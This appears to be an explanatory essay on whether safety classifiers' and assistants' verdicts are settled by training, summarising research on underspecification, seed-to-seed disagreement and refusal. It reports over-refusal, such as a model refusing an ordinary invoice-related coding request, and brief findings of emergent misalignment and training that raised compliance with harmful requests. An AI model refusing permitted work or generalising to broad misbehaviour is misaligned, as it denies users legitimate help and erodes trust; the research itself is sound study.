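D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification, which leaves the verdict unsettled, from a more familiar fault. A skin-cancer classifier learned to rely on the ink that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Because the ink predicted the label in the classifier's data, the best-scoring model had to use it, and every run would make the same mistake on a lesion without ink. In terms of the flag share, that verdict is settled, though it is wrong.

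Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so a fast-spreading disease with short infections can fit them as well as a slower one with long infections. The resulting forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude, and the starting value of D in the fitting determines which forecast the model produces. The nurse's classifier has the same defect because its training data determine only the sum of its weights.

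To look for the effect in full-sized networks, the researchers then trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the seed. The copies averaged about 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Two copies typically disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary photographs from 113 categories, and on 50.9% of photographs in ObjectNet, a collection that shows objects from the same categories in unusual settings. Disagreement between harm classifiers should be lower, because two image models can both be wrong and still disagree, which is impossible when the only verdicts are flag and pass.

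D'Amour and colleagues' work on eye disease is a closer parallel to a new kind of request. Ten copies of a classifier for retina photographs differed only in the random weights with which the last stage of training began. Two of the copies were nearly identical in how well their stated probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease on the four camera types in the training data, but they clearly differed on a fifth type that the data did not include. Accuracy also varied more across the ten copies on the fifth type. It supplied only 287 test images, but the wider spread was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007).

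### Many possible models, one usual result

Training runs can agree even when the data are underspecified. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) defines the degree of underspecification as the volume of one group of models divided by the volume of all models that a network design can express. The group is the largest set of those models that all have low error on the training and validation data but differ from one another in their predictions on other kinds of data. This ratio measures what the data permit. The properties of a learning algorithm that determine which of the permitted models it returns are called its inductive biases.

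One experiment used collages of four small pictures: a handwritten 0 or 1, a photographed 0 or 1, a car or a truck, and a pullover or a coat. In training, all four always matched the label, so a network could label every collage correctly using any one of them. In each test, only one picture matched the label and the other three were random. An ordinarily trained network had learned to use only a few pixels of the handwritten digit, so it scored 99.8% when that digit matched the label and about 50%, which is chance, when any other picture did.

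Teney and colleagues then showed that the other solutions exist. They trained eight networks together, with one penalty that forced the networks to respond to different changes in the image and another that restricted those to changes that occur in natural pictures. After some further training, the best of the eight scored 90.9% on the photographed digits, 81.4% on clothes and 67.4% on vehicles. Networks trained directly on those tests reached 92.4%, 80.8% and 68.6%. They used the test labels to pick the best of the eight each time, so the result does not show that a developer without those labels could identify it.

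If a new collage contains a handwritten 0 and three other pictures that all point to 1, the training data don't determine its label, because no example covers such a case. A classifier trained in the ordinary way would still nearly always label it 0, so the verdict is settled.

A change to the two-weight classifier shows one way this can happen. Suppose the network represents the subject of a request twice as strongly as the asker's intent, so that x₁ is 2 or −2 while x₂ is still 1 or −1. Every training step now adds twice as much to w₁ as to w₂. The nurse's total, 2w₁ − w₂, therefore rises with every step, and the starting weights matter less and less. If training continues until the poisoner's total is 6, the nurse scores 0.98 in the run from (0.3, 0.1) and 0.96 in the run from (0.1, 0.3). Both runs now flag her, even though a classifier that passes her would still fit the labels.

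A large network learns how strongly to weigh features such as subject and intent. The subject may well be the stronger feature, because a word like "paracetamol" appears in the text, whereas intent usually has to be inferred.

Simplicity is the other common explanation of why runs converge. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, set out a result from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models whose weights are not uniquely determined by the data. For a solution u, a region of the weights that fits the data about equally well, they give the approximation

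$$-\log Z_n(u) \approx n\,\ell(u) + \lambda(u)\log n$$

Here n is the number of training examples, ℓ(u) is the solution's average error, λ(u) measures its complexity, and Z is the weight that Bayesian inference gives the region. A solution with a lower total nℓ(u) + λ(u) log n is more probable. Because error is multiplied by n and complexity only by log n, a simple, slightly wrong solution can be more probable than a complicated, accurate one until there is enough training data.

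Suppose the rule "flag anything that mentions a dangerous subject" has an error per example 0.01 higher than a rule that also weighs intent, because the training set includes requests from a few nurses. Suppose also that the rule about intent has a complexity 10 higher. The cruder rule then scores better overall until n reaches about 9,100. Below that, the developer gets a classifier that flags nurses despite having labelled some of their requests correctly.

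The theorem concerns Bayesian inference, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training does not necessarily find the most probable weights. Some evidence from language models suggests that the theorem's conclusion carries over to ordinary training. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly in general. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues in which training reached the generally misaligned solution much more easily than one misaligned only in the narrow domain. This is plausibly because "behave badly" is a simpler rule than "behave badly only when writing code".

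### What language models learn from safety data

The nurse example has real counterparts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* took harmful requests from a safety dataset and had another model remove the harm and keep the rest. "Break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents" became a request about getting documents out of a filing cabinet legally. An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before it was trained to refuse the harmful originals, and 100% afterwards. When the training also included harmless requests and gave them most of the weight, the model still refused 71.4%.

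The choice of harmless examples mattered far more than their number. With about 22,000 ordinary instructions as the harmless examples, the trained model refused 95.75% of the problems in a benchmark of school mathematics. With 248 harmless requests modelled on the cleaned-up ones, it refused 0.99%. As with the single labelled nurse, the choice of labelled examples changed the verdicts, but it did not settle all of them. The model still refused 59% of the requests in a benchmark of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and on one collection of harmful requests the share that got past its refusals rose from 1.4% to 8%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

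*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Suppressing the superficial features that most influenced refusals made the models respond more to the user's intent. But the method selects individual tokens, so it can miss cues that several words create together.

A developer who reads the safety data may not notice which feature the model will learn from it. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers published its training data. About 250 of the training examples correct a false premise, for example after a user asks when James Watt invented the airplane. The trained model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, apparently because it had learned to contradict questions phrased that way, even when their premises were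 true.

Murray and colleagues then retrained the model with different mixtures of data. The model denied fewer true facts when they removed the false-premise examples, or when they added examples in which it answers a question of the same form whose premise is true. With every mixture, it still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so all of these models would have passed a test made up only of false claims. Their general explanation is that training data for assistants include examples of a behaviour but few examples of where it should stop. Refusal seems to work in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the financial vocabulary, though they had no access to that model's training data.

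More varied data can change which rule a model learns, even when the misleading pattern stays in place. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on prompts governed by abstract rules. In the most biased version, each token always played the same role, so a model could succeed by memorising the tokens and ignoring the rule. The test then swapped the roles. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while those trained with a larger vocabulary passed, even at the maximum bias. Memorisation is presumably no longer the easy solution when there are many tokens. This suggests that a safety classifier is less likely to react to the subject alone if the harmful requests in its training data cover many subjects rather than a few. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* similarly recommends training ethical judgment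 in general on more types of decision and more contexts for each.

### Pretraining as the starting point

The two-weight example started from random weights, but safety training starts from a pretrained model and so inherits whatever features and associations pretraining left behind. D'Amour and colleagues measured this effect in BERT, an early language model, by pretraining it five times with different seeds and fine-tuning each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and people's. They then tested for gender stereotypes by checking whether a model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these leanings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, and models from the same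 pretraining run tended to resemble one another.

Teney and colleagues found a sharper version of this with classifiers that label tissue images as tumour or normal. Earlier researchers had trained ten networks on images from some hospitals, and accuracy on a new hospital varied widely with the seed. When Teney and colleagues froze one of those networks and retrained only its final layer, accuracy on the new hospital was 68.4%, with a variation of only 0.1 points across six seeds. Almost all the variation between seeds had therefore come from the learned features rather than the final layer. Anthropic's compact classifier is similarly a single layer of weights on top of a finished assistant's internal numbers. If the parallel holds, its verdicts on unseen cases would be nearly the same each time it was trained on the same assistant, but could change when Anthropic trains a new assistant.

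Verdicts also depend on how the developer attaches the classifier to the pretrained model. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) describes conflicting findings on whether fine-tuned language models generalise to unfamiliar data. A 2022 study by Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning a pretrained network with a new, randomly initialised output layer can distort its existing features and make it generalise poorly. Later studies reported strong generalisation, but they used prompts with a fixed pattern instead of a new output layer, so the results are not directly comparable. Two developers with the same pretrained model and the same labels could therefore get different verdicts on a new kind of request because they attached the classifier differently.

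### Biases that runs share

The evidence suggests that the training recipe usually matters more than the random seed in cases that the examples leave open. If the seed decided all of those cases, safety training would be close to useless outside the situations its designers anticipated. *Safety for Whom?* found that adding examples near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests changed a model's behaviour much more than changing the seed did. Over-refusal was the least stable of the paper's measures, and the rate at which models complied with harmful requests never differed by more than 0.023 between the two seeds. But overall rates from two seeds are weak evidence about individual requests.

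Different models share some biases. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained three language models to show more of one trait at a time, from a list of 24, and measured how the other traits changed. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, the same model before its assistant training, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. With 50 sample answers per trait to train on, the side effects in one model correlated at 0.71 with those in the other two. Some of these side effects concerned refusal. Training for cooperation made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, although the trait's description doesn't mention harm.

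This agreement depended on the training method. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that show the trait, produced side effects that correlated at only 0.42 with those from training on sample answers. Two of the three models are also closely related, and Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so they could not separate the effect of the random seed from the differences between models.

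Shared biases were hard to predict. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a description of the experiment, without any results, and asked it to forecast the side effects. Its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.35 with the actual side effects, half what the researchers got by training the other two models and observing their side effects.

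## If people agree with a verdict once they see it, was it predictable?

If people agree with a verdict after seeing it, that is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it. Met-case agreement is the share of people who endorse a verdict once the case has occurred and a system has judged it. It can be high even when predictability from training is low, meaning that nobody could have reliably predicted the verdict from the training recipe and data.

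### The druids and the aeroplane

The philosopher Mark Wilson illustrated the gap in "Predicate Meets Property" (1982) with a story about druids on an isolated island where the only things that fly are birds. An aeroplane passes overhead, and the druids call it a bird. If they had first seen it on the ground, they would have called it a house.

*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman 1999) explains why either answer would feel right to the druids. Edwin, a druid, uses the word "ave" for the island's birds, and he believes both that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. Nothing on the island has ever made him choose between these beliefs. If he first sees a plane in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that some aves are not alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he decides that it is not an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that some flying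 things are not aves. Either way, he and his neighbours think he is using the word as he always has. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* gives the house example, in which Edwin sees a crashed aircraft from a distance and takes it for a new house. When he finds that it isn't made of wood, he gives up his belief that all houses are wooden and goes on calling it a house.

In a survey after either event, all the druids would agree with the verdict. But someone who had studied every past use of "ave" could not have predicted the verdict without knowing where the plane would turn up, and Jackman concludes that there may be no way to tell in advance. The druids are in much the same position as the classifier that learned from one poisoner and one cook, because the plane, like the nurse, separates two features that had always occurred together.

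Jackman also gives a case from zoology. Naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" around 1820 for a zebra in Kenya, and a few years later "Chapman's zebra" for a different-looking one in what is now Zimbabwe. They then discovered that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and shade into each other. If they had explored the Zambezi first, Jackman thinks, "Grant's zebra" would probably have come to mean the whole species. If a team writes its labelling guidelines case by case, the guidelines may likewise depend on which cases it sees first.

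Jackman uses these examples to defend temporal externalism, the view that the later use of a word helps determine what its speakers meant earlier. On this view, if Edwin ends up calling planes aves, he meant "flying thing" all along. *Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?* objects that Edwin would then need beliefs whose content allows for events he has not yet encountered, and that defenders of the view have not explained how a belief could have such content. This dispute hardly matters for prediction, because Jackman accepts that if the future is open, the meaning was not yet settled when the druids were using the word. Later rulings on a content policy might therefore make an earlier verdict correct in retrospect, but they could not have helped anyone predict it.

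### Two sets of a hundred cases

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 100 unseen cases, and people agree on the right verdict for each. In set A, each training run independently gives the endorsed verdict on each case with probability 0.8. In set B, every run is right about the same 80 cases and wrong about the same 20. The expected accuracy is 80% in both sets, but two runs agree on

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

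of the cases in set A, and on all of them in set B.

| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one run | 80% | 80% |
| Cases where two runs are both right | 64 | 80 |
| Cases where two runs are both wrong | 4 | 20 |
| Cases where two runs disagree | 32 | 0 |
| Best possible forecast of one run's verdicts | 80% right | 100% right |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five runs | 94% | 80% |

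A developer who trains only one model can't tell these sets apart. The score in set A would vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points, but a single run doesn't show this. Errors in set A differ from run to run, so a vote across runs removes most of them. Set B needs better labels or a different learner, because all the runs make the same mistakes.

The developer can find the difference by training a second model and counting how often the two agree, which requires no labels. If two runs agree on a share c of the cases on average, then even a forecaster who knew every flag share q(x) could not predict more than a certain share m of the verdicts, where

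$$c \le m \le \frac{1+\sqrt{2c-1}}{2}$$

If the runs agree on 68% of cases, then m, the largest share of verdicts anyone could predict, is between 68% and 80%. Set A is at the top of that range because every case in it is equally uncertain. If the runs instead always agreed on 36 of 100 cases and split evenly on the other 64, they would still agree on 68% of cases, but m would be only 68%.

High accuracy limits how often two runs can disagree. If each is 99% accurate, they can disagree on at most 2% of cases. But this limit applies to the test as a whole. If 2% of the cases are of a new kind, and each run gets half of those wrong and everything else right, both are 99% accurate overall, yet they could disagree on every case of the new kind.

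### Endorsed or not, predictable or not

The invented examples below combine the two measures. The figures again assume a hundred runs of one recipe.

| | Predictable from training | Not predictable from training |
|---|---|---|
| **People endorse the verdict** | An assistant refuses to write a message from a "grandson" who has lost his phone and needs money. The data contain many such scams, and all 100 runs refuse. | A harm classifier flags the agent that revoked eleven colleagues' access. Most reviewers agree, but 46 runs would have passed it. |
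| **People reject the verdict** | A harm classifier flags the nurse's question about paracetamol. The subject is a much stronger feature than intent, so every run flags her. | A harm classifier blocks an agent from switching off its user's own alarm after he asked to sleep in. Only 45 runs would block it. |

An ordinary test counts both cases in the top row as successes, though only the scam verdict would reliably survive retraining with a new seed. In the bottom row, the error in the nurse's case will show up in any run, so the developer can find it once and correct it by adding labelled examples. The error in the alarm case may disappear after retraining, and the developer may wrongly conclude that some other change fixed it.

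The letters from the dead mother do not fit neatly into the table. Nearly every run refused them, but readers of the data did not predict the refusal, and people disagree about whether it was right.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

In ordinary image classification, two training runs of a model can disagree almost as often as each is wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained copies of a network on the same 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. When the copies differed only in their starting weights, they were wrong on 33.7% of test photographs on average, and two copies disagreed on 30.7%. When only the order of the data differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. The near-match is surprising because copies trained on the same data could have shared most of their mistakes and disagreed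 far less. It suggests that a developer could estimate a model's error by training it twice and comparing the outputs on unlabelled cases.

Jiang and colleagues proved that a run's error rate and the rate at which two runs disagree are equal on average, over the randomness of training, if the runs taken together are calibrated. For harm, calibration means that among all the cases that a share q of runs would flag, a share q really are harmful. Suppose 80% of runs flag each of 100 cases, and 80 of those cases are harmful. On average, a run misses 16 of the 80 harmful cases and flags 16 of the 20 harmless ones, so it is wrong on 32%. The probability that one run flags a case and another passes it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, also 32%. For any q, both rates are 2q(1 − q), so if calibration holds at every level of q, the two rates are equal over the whole test.

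Neither set A nor set B is calibrated. In set A, the cases that 80% of runs flag are all harmful, so the runs are collectively underconfident, and their 32% disagreement overstates their 20% error. In set B, all the runs can flag a harmless case, so they are overconfident, and their disagreement is zero. Comparing runs therefore can't reveal a shared mistake, such as every run flagging the nurse.

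The equality also holds on average, not for each individual case. Jiang and colleagues note that many photographs have more disagreement than error and many others have the reverse, and that these differences happen to cancel out. The estimate therefore can't show a user whether the verdict on her own request was right.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that the theorem follows almost immediately from the definition of calibration. Disagreement between runs is the error rate the runs would have if their probabilities were correct, so it can't independently check whether those probabilities are correct. In one of their examples, 70% of cases are harmful and each run flags any given case with probability 0.2. Two runs still agree on 68% of cases, exactly as in set A, but each is right on only 38%.

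Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that the method is circular. Relying on disagreement requires knowing that the runs are calibrated on the new cases, and checking this requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after seeing a draft of the reply. Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds pictures from another source. Calibration was worse on CINIC-10, and on both collections it got worse on the cases where the networks disagreed more, which are the cases where a developer would most want a trustworthy estimate.

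In the same experiment, error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, though calibration could not explain why. Jiang and colleagues had trained pairs of networks on one kind of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. With pretrained networks, the equality roughly held except when the networks were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, or trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

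A later explanation of the equality between error and disagreement doesn't assume calibration. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, compared what 20 networks had learned and found a few features that occur in many pictures and many that are rare. More of the networks had learned the common features, and networks that shared more features tended to share more errors. They derived the equality from a simplified model in which each picture has either a few common features or many rare ones, and used the model to construct natural-looking data on which the equality fails. They could also predict the effect of merging several classes into one, which is a concern for harm classifiers because the label "harmful" covers many very different requests.

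### Agreement on unfamiliar data

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, needed a weaker assumption because they didn't expect disagreement to equal error. They built on an earlier finding by Miller and colleagues. If many models are plotted by their accuracy on familiar data and on a particular kind of unfamiliar data, the points often lie close to a straight line, after a standard rescaling that stretches out values near 0 and 1. Baek and colleagues found that when this happens, the agreement between pairs of neural networks lies on nearly the same line. If Φ⁻¹ is the rescaling, the two relations are

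$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Agr}_{\text{old}}) + b$$

with about the same slope a and constant b. A developer can measure how often several networks agree on familiar and unfamiliar cases, fit the second line without labels, and then use it to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate for the unfamiliar cases.

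For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line has a slope of 0.870 and a constant of −0.239, so a network that scores 95% on clear photographs would score about 88.3% in fog. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to accuracy, using labels, gives 87.4%. On most of the collections where the points lay on a line, the estimates were within about two percentage points of the true accuracy on average. But on CIFAR-10.2, a fresh set of photographs meant to resemble CIFAR-10, they were off by 3.9 percentage points.

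The method performs worse on shifts where accuracy does not follow a line. On images of cancer tissue from other laboratories, the line accounted for only 26% of the variation in accuracy. The average error was about 5.5 points on those images and about 5 points on photographs from wildlife cameras. A developer could anticipate these failures without labels, because agreement was also scattered on both collections. Earlier methods that Baek and colleagues tested had no such check. The lines for agreement and accuracy also seem to match only for neural networks. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, agreement often followed a line, but not the same one as accuracy.

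Harm classifiers are usually neural networks, but developers seldom train them from scratch. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested the method on several copies of one pretrained model, each given a little further training. When the copies differed only in the order or selection of their training examples, they were less accurate on unfamiliar data but agreed almost as often as on familiar data, so the method would have overestimated their accuracy. The agreement and accuracy lines matched reliably only when each copy started with a different random final layer. In a test on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, using a single trained layer on top of a frozen image model, the estimate was off by an average of 14.6% of the true accuracy with random final layers and 37.0% when only the order of the data changed.

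This is a serious limit for classifiers that Anthropic builds on top of a finished assistant, because copies built on the same assistant may agree on a new kind of request whether or not the verdict is right. Copies built on different pretrained models would be a better test. On language tasks, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* found that accuracy and agreement followed matching linear trends even when the models came from different pretraining data. But that result concerns accuracy on new data, and a verdict can be predictable from one developer's recipe even if it changes when another developer starts from a different model.

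### Reviewers who have already seen the verdict

These methods assume that the right label exists before the classifier returns its verdict. That assumption is safe for photographs of trucks. But for a new kind of request or action, the druid example suggests that what people see first can determine what they later endorse, and reviewers often see the classifier's verdict first.

To see how much this could inflate met-case agreement, suppose half of the reviewers would flag the folder action if they judged it alone, and 40% of all reviewers go along with the verdict on the screen whatever their own view. If the screen shows a flag, those 40% endorse it, and so do half of the remaining 60%, for a total of 70%. A pass would also get 70%, so the developer would see a clear majority for whichever verdict the deployed classifier returned. With the same 40% going along, the apparent accuracy in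 set A would rise from 80% to 88%, but two runs would still agree on only 68% of cases.

The developer can measure this by showing a randomly chosen half of the reviewers a flag and the other half a pass for the same case. If p_F and p_P are the shares who endorse each, and d is the share who defer to the screen, then

$$p_F + p_P = 1 + d$$

If reviewers ignored the screen, the shares would add up to 100%. In the folder example they add up to 140%, and the extra 40% is the share of reviewers who defer.

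For labels meant to score a classifier, the simplest remedy is to collect them blind. Several people each label the case without seeing any verdict, any score or one another's answers, and the developer then compares the classifier's verdict with theirs. The reviewers also need a neutral description of the case. "Removed eleven outside permissions" and "locked out eleven colleagues" may describe the same action by an agent, but they could lead reviewers to opposite verdicts, much as the place where the plane first appears influences Edwin. If two groups read different but accurate descriptions and reach different majorities, people have not settled the case either, so scoring a classifier against one of the two labels would be arbitrary.

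Reviewers who label blind may miss something that a verdict would have brought to their attention. Someone who passes the folder action at first might reconsider when the classifier's flag makes her notice that the user never mentioned access. A developer can keep the benefit of showing verdicts by recording a blind label first, then showing a randomly chosen verdict and letting the reviewer revise. If reviewers move towards whichever verdict they see, they are probably deferring to it. If they mostly move towards a flag even after seeing a pass, a second look has probably changed their minds about the case itself.

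## Would a second training run give the same verdicts?

A second training run would give the same verdict on most cases, but it changes more verdicts than the two models' nearly equal test scores suggest. Researchers have measured this by retraining toxicity classifiers and small assistants many times. When they repeated only the last stage of a toxicity classifier's training, two copies disagreed on about one verdict in twelve. Repeating only an assistant's safety training barely changed which requests it refused, but repeating its pretraining as well changed its refusals noticeably.

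### Ambiguity, discrepancy and pairwise disagreement

Predictive multiplicity means that models of about equal accuracy return conflicting verdicts on individual cases. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two measures of it. Both start from a baseline classifier f₀, such as the one a company has deployed, and a set of n labelled cases. Write $F_\varepsilon$ for the competing classifiers, meaning all those of the same design whose error rate on the cases is at most ε above the baseline's. Then

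$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\max_{f \in F_\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \neq f_0(x_i)]$$

$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{f \in F_\varepsilon}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \neq f_0(x_i)]$$

where 𝟙[…] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if not. Ambiguity allows a different dissenting classifier for each case, so it gives the share of cases whose verdict depends on the choice of model. Discrepancy requires one classifier to do all the dissenting, so it gives the largest share of verdicts that could change if the company swapped its model for a competing one.

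Marx and colleagues illustrate the difference with 100 cases described by two yes-or-no features. The correct label is positive when exactly one of the features is present. No linear classifier gets more than 75 cases right, and four different ones reach that score. Any two of these four disagree on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. But no case gets the same verdict from all four, so the ambiguity is 100%.

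High accuracy limits how often two classifiers can disagree. If a competing classifier's error rate is at most ε above the baseline's error rate, R(f₀), the two can disagree on at most a share 2R(f₀) + ε of cases. With a baseline error rate of 1% and a tolerance ε of 0.5 percentage points, replacing the baseline with a competing classifier would change at most 2.5% of verdicts. Ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least one competing classifier contradicts the baseline, has no such limit. Each competing classifier could correct all the baseline's errors and make new ones on a different 1.5% of cases. With 66 such classifiers, at least one would contradict the baseline on every case.

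Marx and colleagues measured how much similarly accurate classifiers disagree on eight datasets about people in the US criminal justice system, where classifiers predict outcomes such as a new arrest. The news organisation ProPublica compiled one of these datasets, which covers people scored by a risk tool called COMPAS. On that dataset, the baseline classifier was wrong about 32.7% of people. Among classifiers at most one percentage point less accurate, one contradicted the baseline on 17% of people, and 44% of people got a prediction that conflicted with the baseline's from at least one. Across the eight datasets, the share of people with at least one such conflicting prediction ranged from 4% to 53%.

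These figures describe the disagreement the data permit, which can be more than ordinary training produces. The method searches for the classifier within the tolerance that disagrees most, even if an ordinary training run would never find it. When Marx and colleagues instead fitted 1,100 classifiers with a standard tool, varying its settings, ambiguity on the COMPAS data was only 10% and discrepancy 7%.

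The flag share q(x) concerns only the models that a recipe actually returns, so estimating it requires a sample of real training runs. If k of M runs flag a case, the share of pairs of runs that disagree on it is

$$\frac{2k(M-k)}{M(M-1)}$$

This is the pairwise disagreement, and it estimates 2q(1 − q), the probability that two fresh runs return opposite verdicts.

### Forty copies of a toxicity classifier

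Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, collected such a sample for classifiers that label online statements as toxic or not. They took the most accurate of the eight toxicity classifiers with more than 3,000 downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and repeated the last stage of its training 40 times on the same data, ToxiGen. They varied only the seed, which determines the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. They kept the 35 copies whose error stayed within a statistical margin of the published classifier's. They did the same with a runner-up trained on the Jigsaw dataset, and tested both sets of copies on four collections of statements.

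| | ToxiGen classifier | Jigsaw classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Copies trained | 40 | 20 |
| Copies kept | 35 | 16 |
| Average pairwise disagreement | 8.3% | 6.9% |
| Statements on which at least two copies disagree | 34.2% | 23.9% |

Gomez and colleagues call the last row arbitrariness, which resembles ambiguity but needs no baseline. They compare the ToxiGen figure to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases, but this overstates how random the verdicts are. If the verdicts on 34% of statements were coin flips, two copies would disagree on 17% of all statements, but they disagreed on half that. The researchers calculated that a typical contested statement split the copies 86% to 14%, or about 30 to 5.

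Arbitrariness also rises with the number of copies. If each run has a 0.02 probability of flagging a certain statement, two runs agree on it 96% of the time, but there is a 51% chance that at least one of 35 runs flags it. The Jigsaw classifier's figure may be lower partly because it had only 16 copies. Pairwise disagreement does not grow with the number of copies, so it better indicates whether a second run would return the same verdict. Two copies of the ToxiGen classifier agreed on 91.7% of statements. By the inequality in the previous section, even someone who knew every flag share could have predicted at most 95.7% of one copy's verdicts.

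The copies agreed with one another much more than they agreed with people. The published ToxiGen classifier labeled 83.4% of the statements in its own collection correctly but only 58.1% of those in DynaHate, a collection designed to be difficult for classifiers. Yet pairwise disagreement between the copies rose only from 6.8% to 8.4%. If the copies were about as accurate as the published model, two of them were both wrong on about 38% of the DynaHate statements, so retraining with a new seed would not have removed most of the errors there.

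Some of the unsettled verdicts were on easy cases. In two further collections, several people had labelled each statement without seeing the others' labels or the models' verdicts. Copies trained with different seeds disagreed more on statements that divided the labellers, but they also contradicted one another on statements that every labeller had given the same label.

### Who gets the unsettled verdicts

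Verdicts conflict more often for some groups than for others. On the data about arrests for violent crime, Marx and colleagues found conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people, at a tolerance of one percentage point. Gomez and colleagues found that the ToxiGen copies gave conflicting verdicts on 35% of anti-LGBTQ statements and about 30% of statements against women or men. The gap was wider for the Jigsaw copies, whose verdicts conflicted on racist statements more than twice as often as on statements against women or men. An earlier passage in the paper gives 38% for statements about race and 20% for misogynistic or misandrist ones, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but both passages show more conflict on statements about race.

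Gomez and colleagues argue from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights that a restriction on speech must follow a rule. On this view, a removal that depends on a random seed is a violation even if the statement was toxic, and it is discriminatory if this happens more often to some groups' statements. A platform could reply that it applies the same weights to everybody, and that statements about some groups may be harder to judge. Gomez and colleagues answer that an uneven rate would be discriminatory even if it had a clear explanation. Their strongest practical point is that nobody can contest such a removal by examining the deployed model, because its dependence on the seed can be seen only by comparing that model with others.

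### A hundred and fifty small assistants

All the copies of a toxicity classifier began from the same pretrained network. Chang and colleagues also varied the pretraining, which is much longer and more expensive. They used DataDecide, a public suite of models with one billion parameters (adjustable weights). It has three models for each of 25 pretraining corpora, and the three differ only in their seed. They put each of these 75 models through the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 assistants. Each assistant replied 20 times to each of 3,212 prompts, all harmful requests inside jailbreaks. Another model, WildGuard, judged which replies were refusals.

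This gives each assistant a list of 3,212 non-refusal rates, and the correlation between two lists measures how closely they match. Twenty replies give only a rough estimate of a rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore estimated each model's reliability by comparing its odd-numbered replies with its even-numbered ones, and divided the raw correlation by that reliability. Among twelve of the models, for instance, reliability was about 0.945, so a raw correlation of 0.930 became 0.984.

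Chang and colleagues call each corpus, with its filtering and mixing, a data recipe. A full training recipe also includes the model's design and the safety data, which were the same for all 150 assistants. Two pretraining runs on one corpus therefore use the same training recipe, and the correlation between them bears directly on whether training fixes the verdicts.

| What two assistants have in common | Correlation | Extra share of the variation |
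|---|---|---|
| Model design and safety training | 0.779 | 77.9% |
| Also the pretraining corpus | 0.811 | 3.2% |
| Also the pretraining run | 0.984 | 17.3% |
| Also the order of the safety examples | about 1.000 | 1.6% |

The last column comes from a simple model in which an assistant's rate on each prompt is the sum of four independent parts, one for each row, and each part has the same variance in every assistant. The correlation between two assistants is then the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common.

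One reading of the table is reassuring, since nearly four-fifths of the variation between prompts is common to every assistant, including those with different corpora and different seeds. Chang and colleagues also took the tenth of prompts that each assistant refused least often, and found that an assistant from another run on the same corpus failed to refuse them 93% as often as the first.

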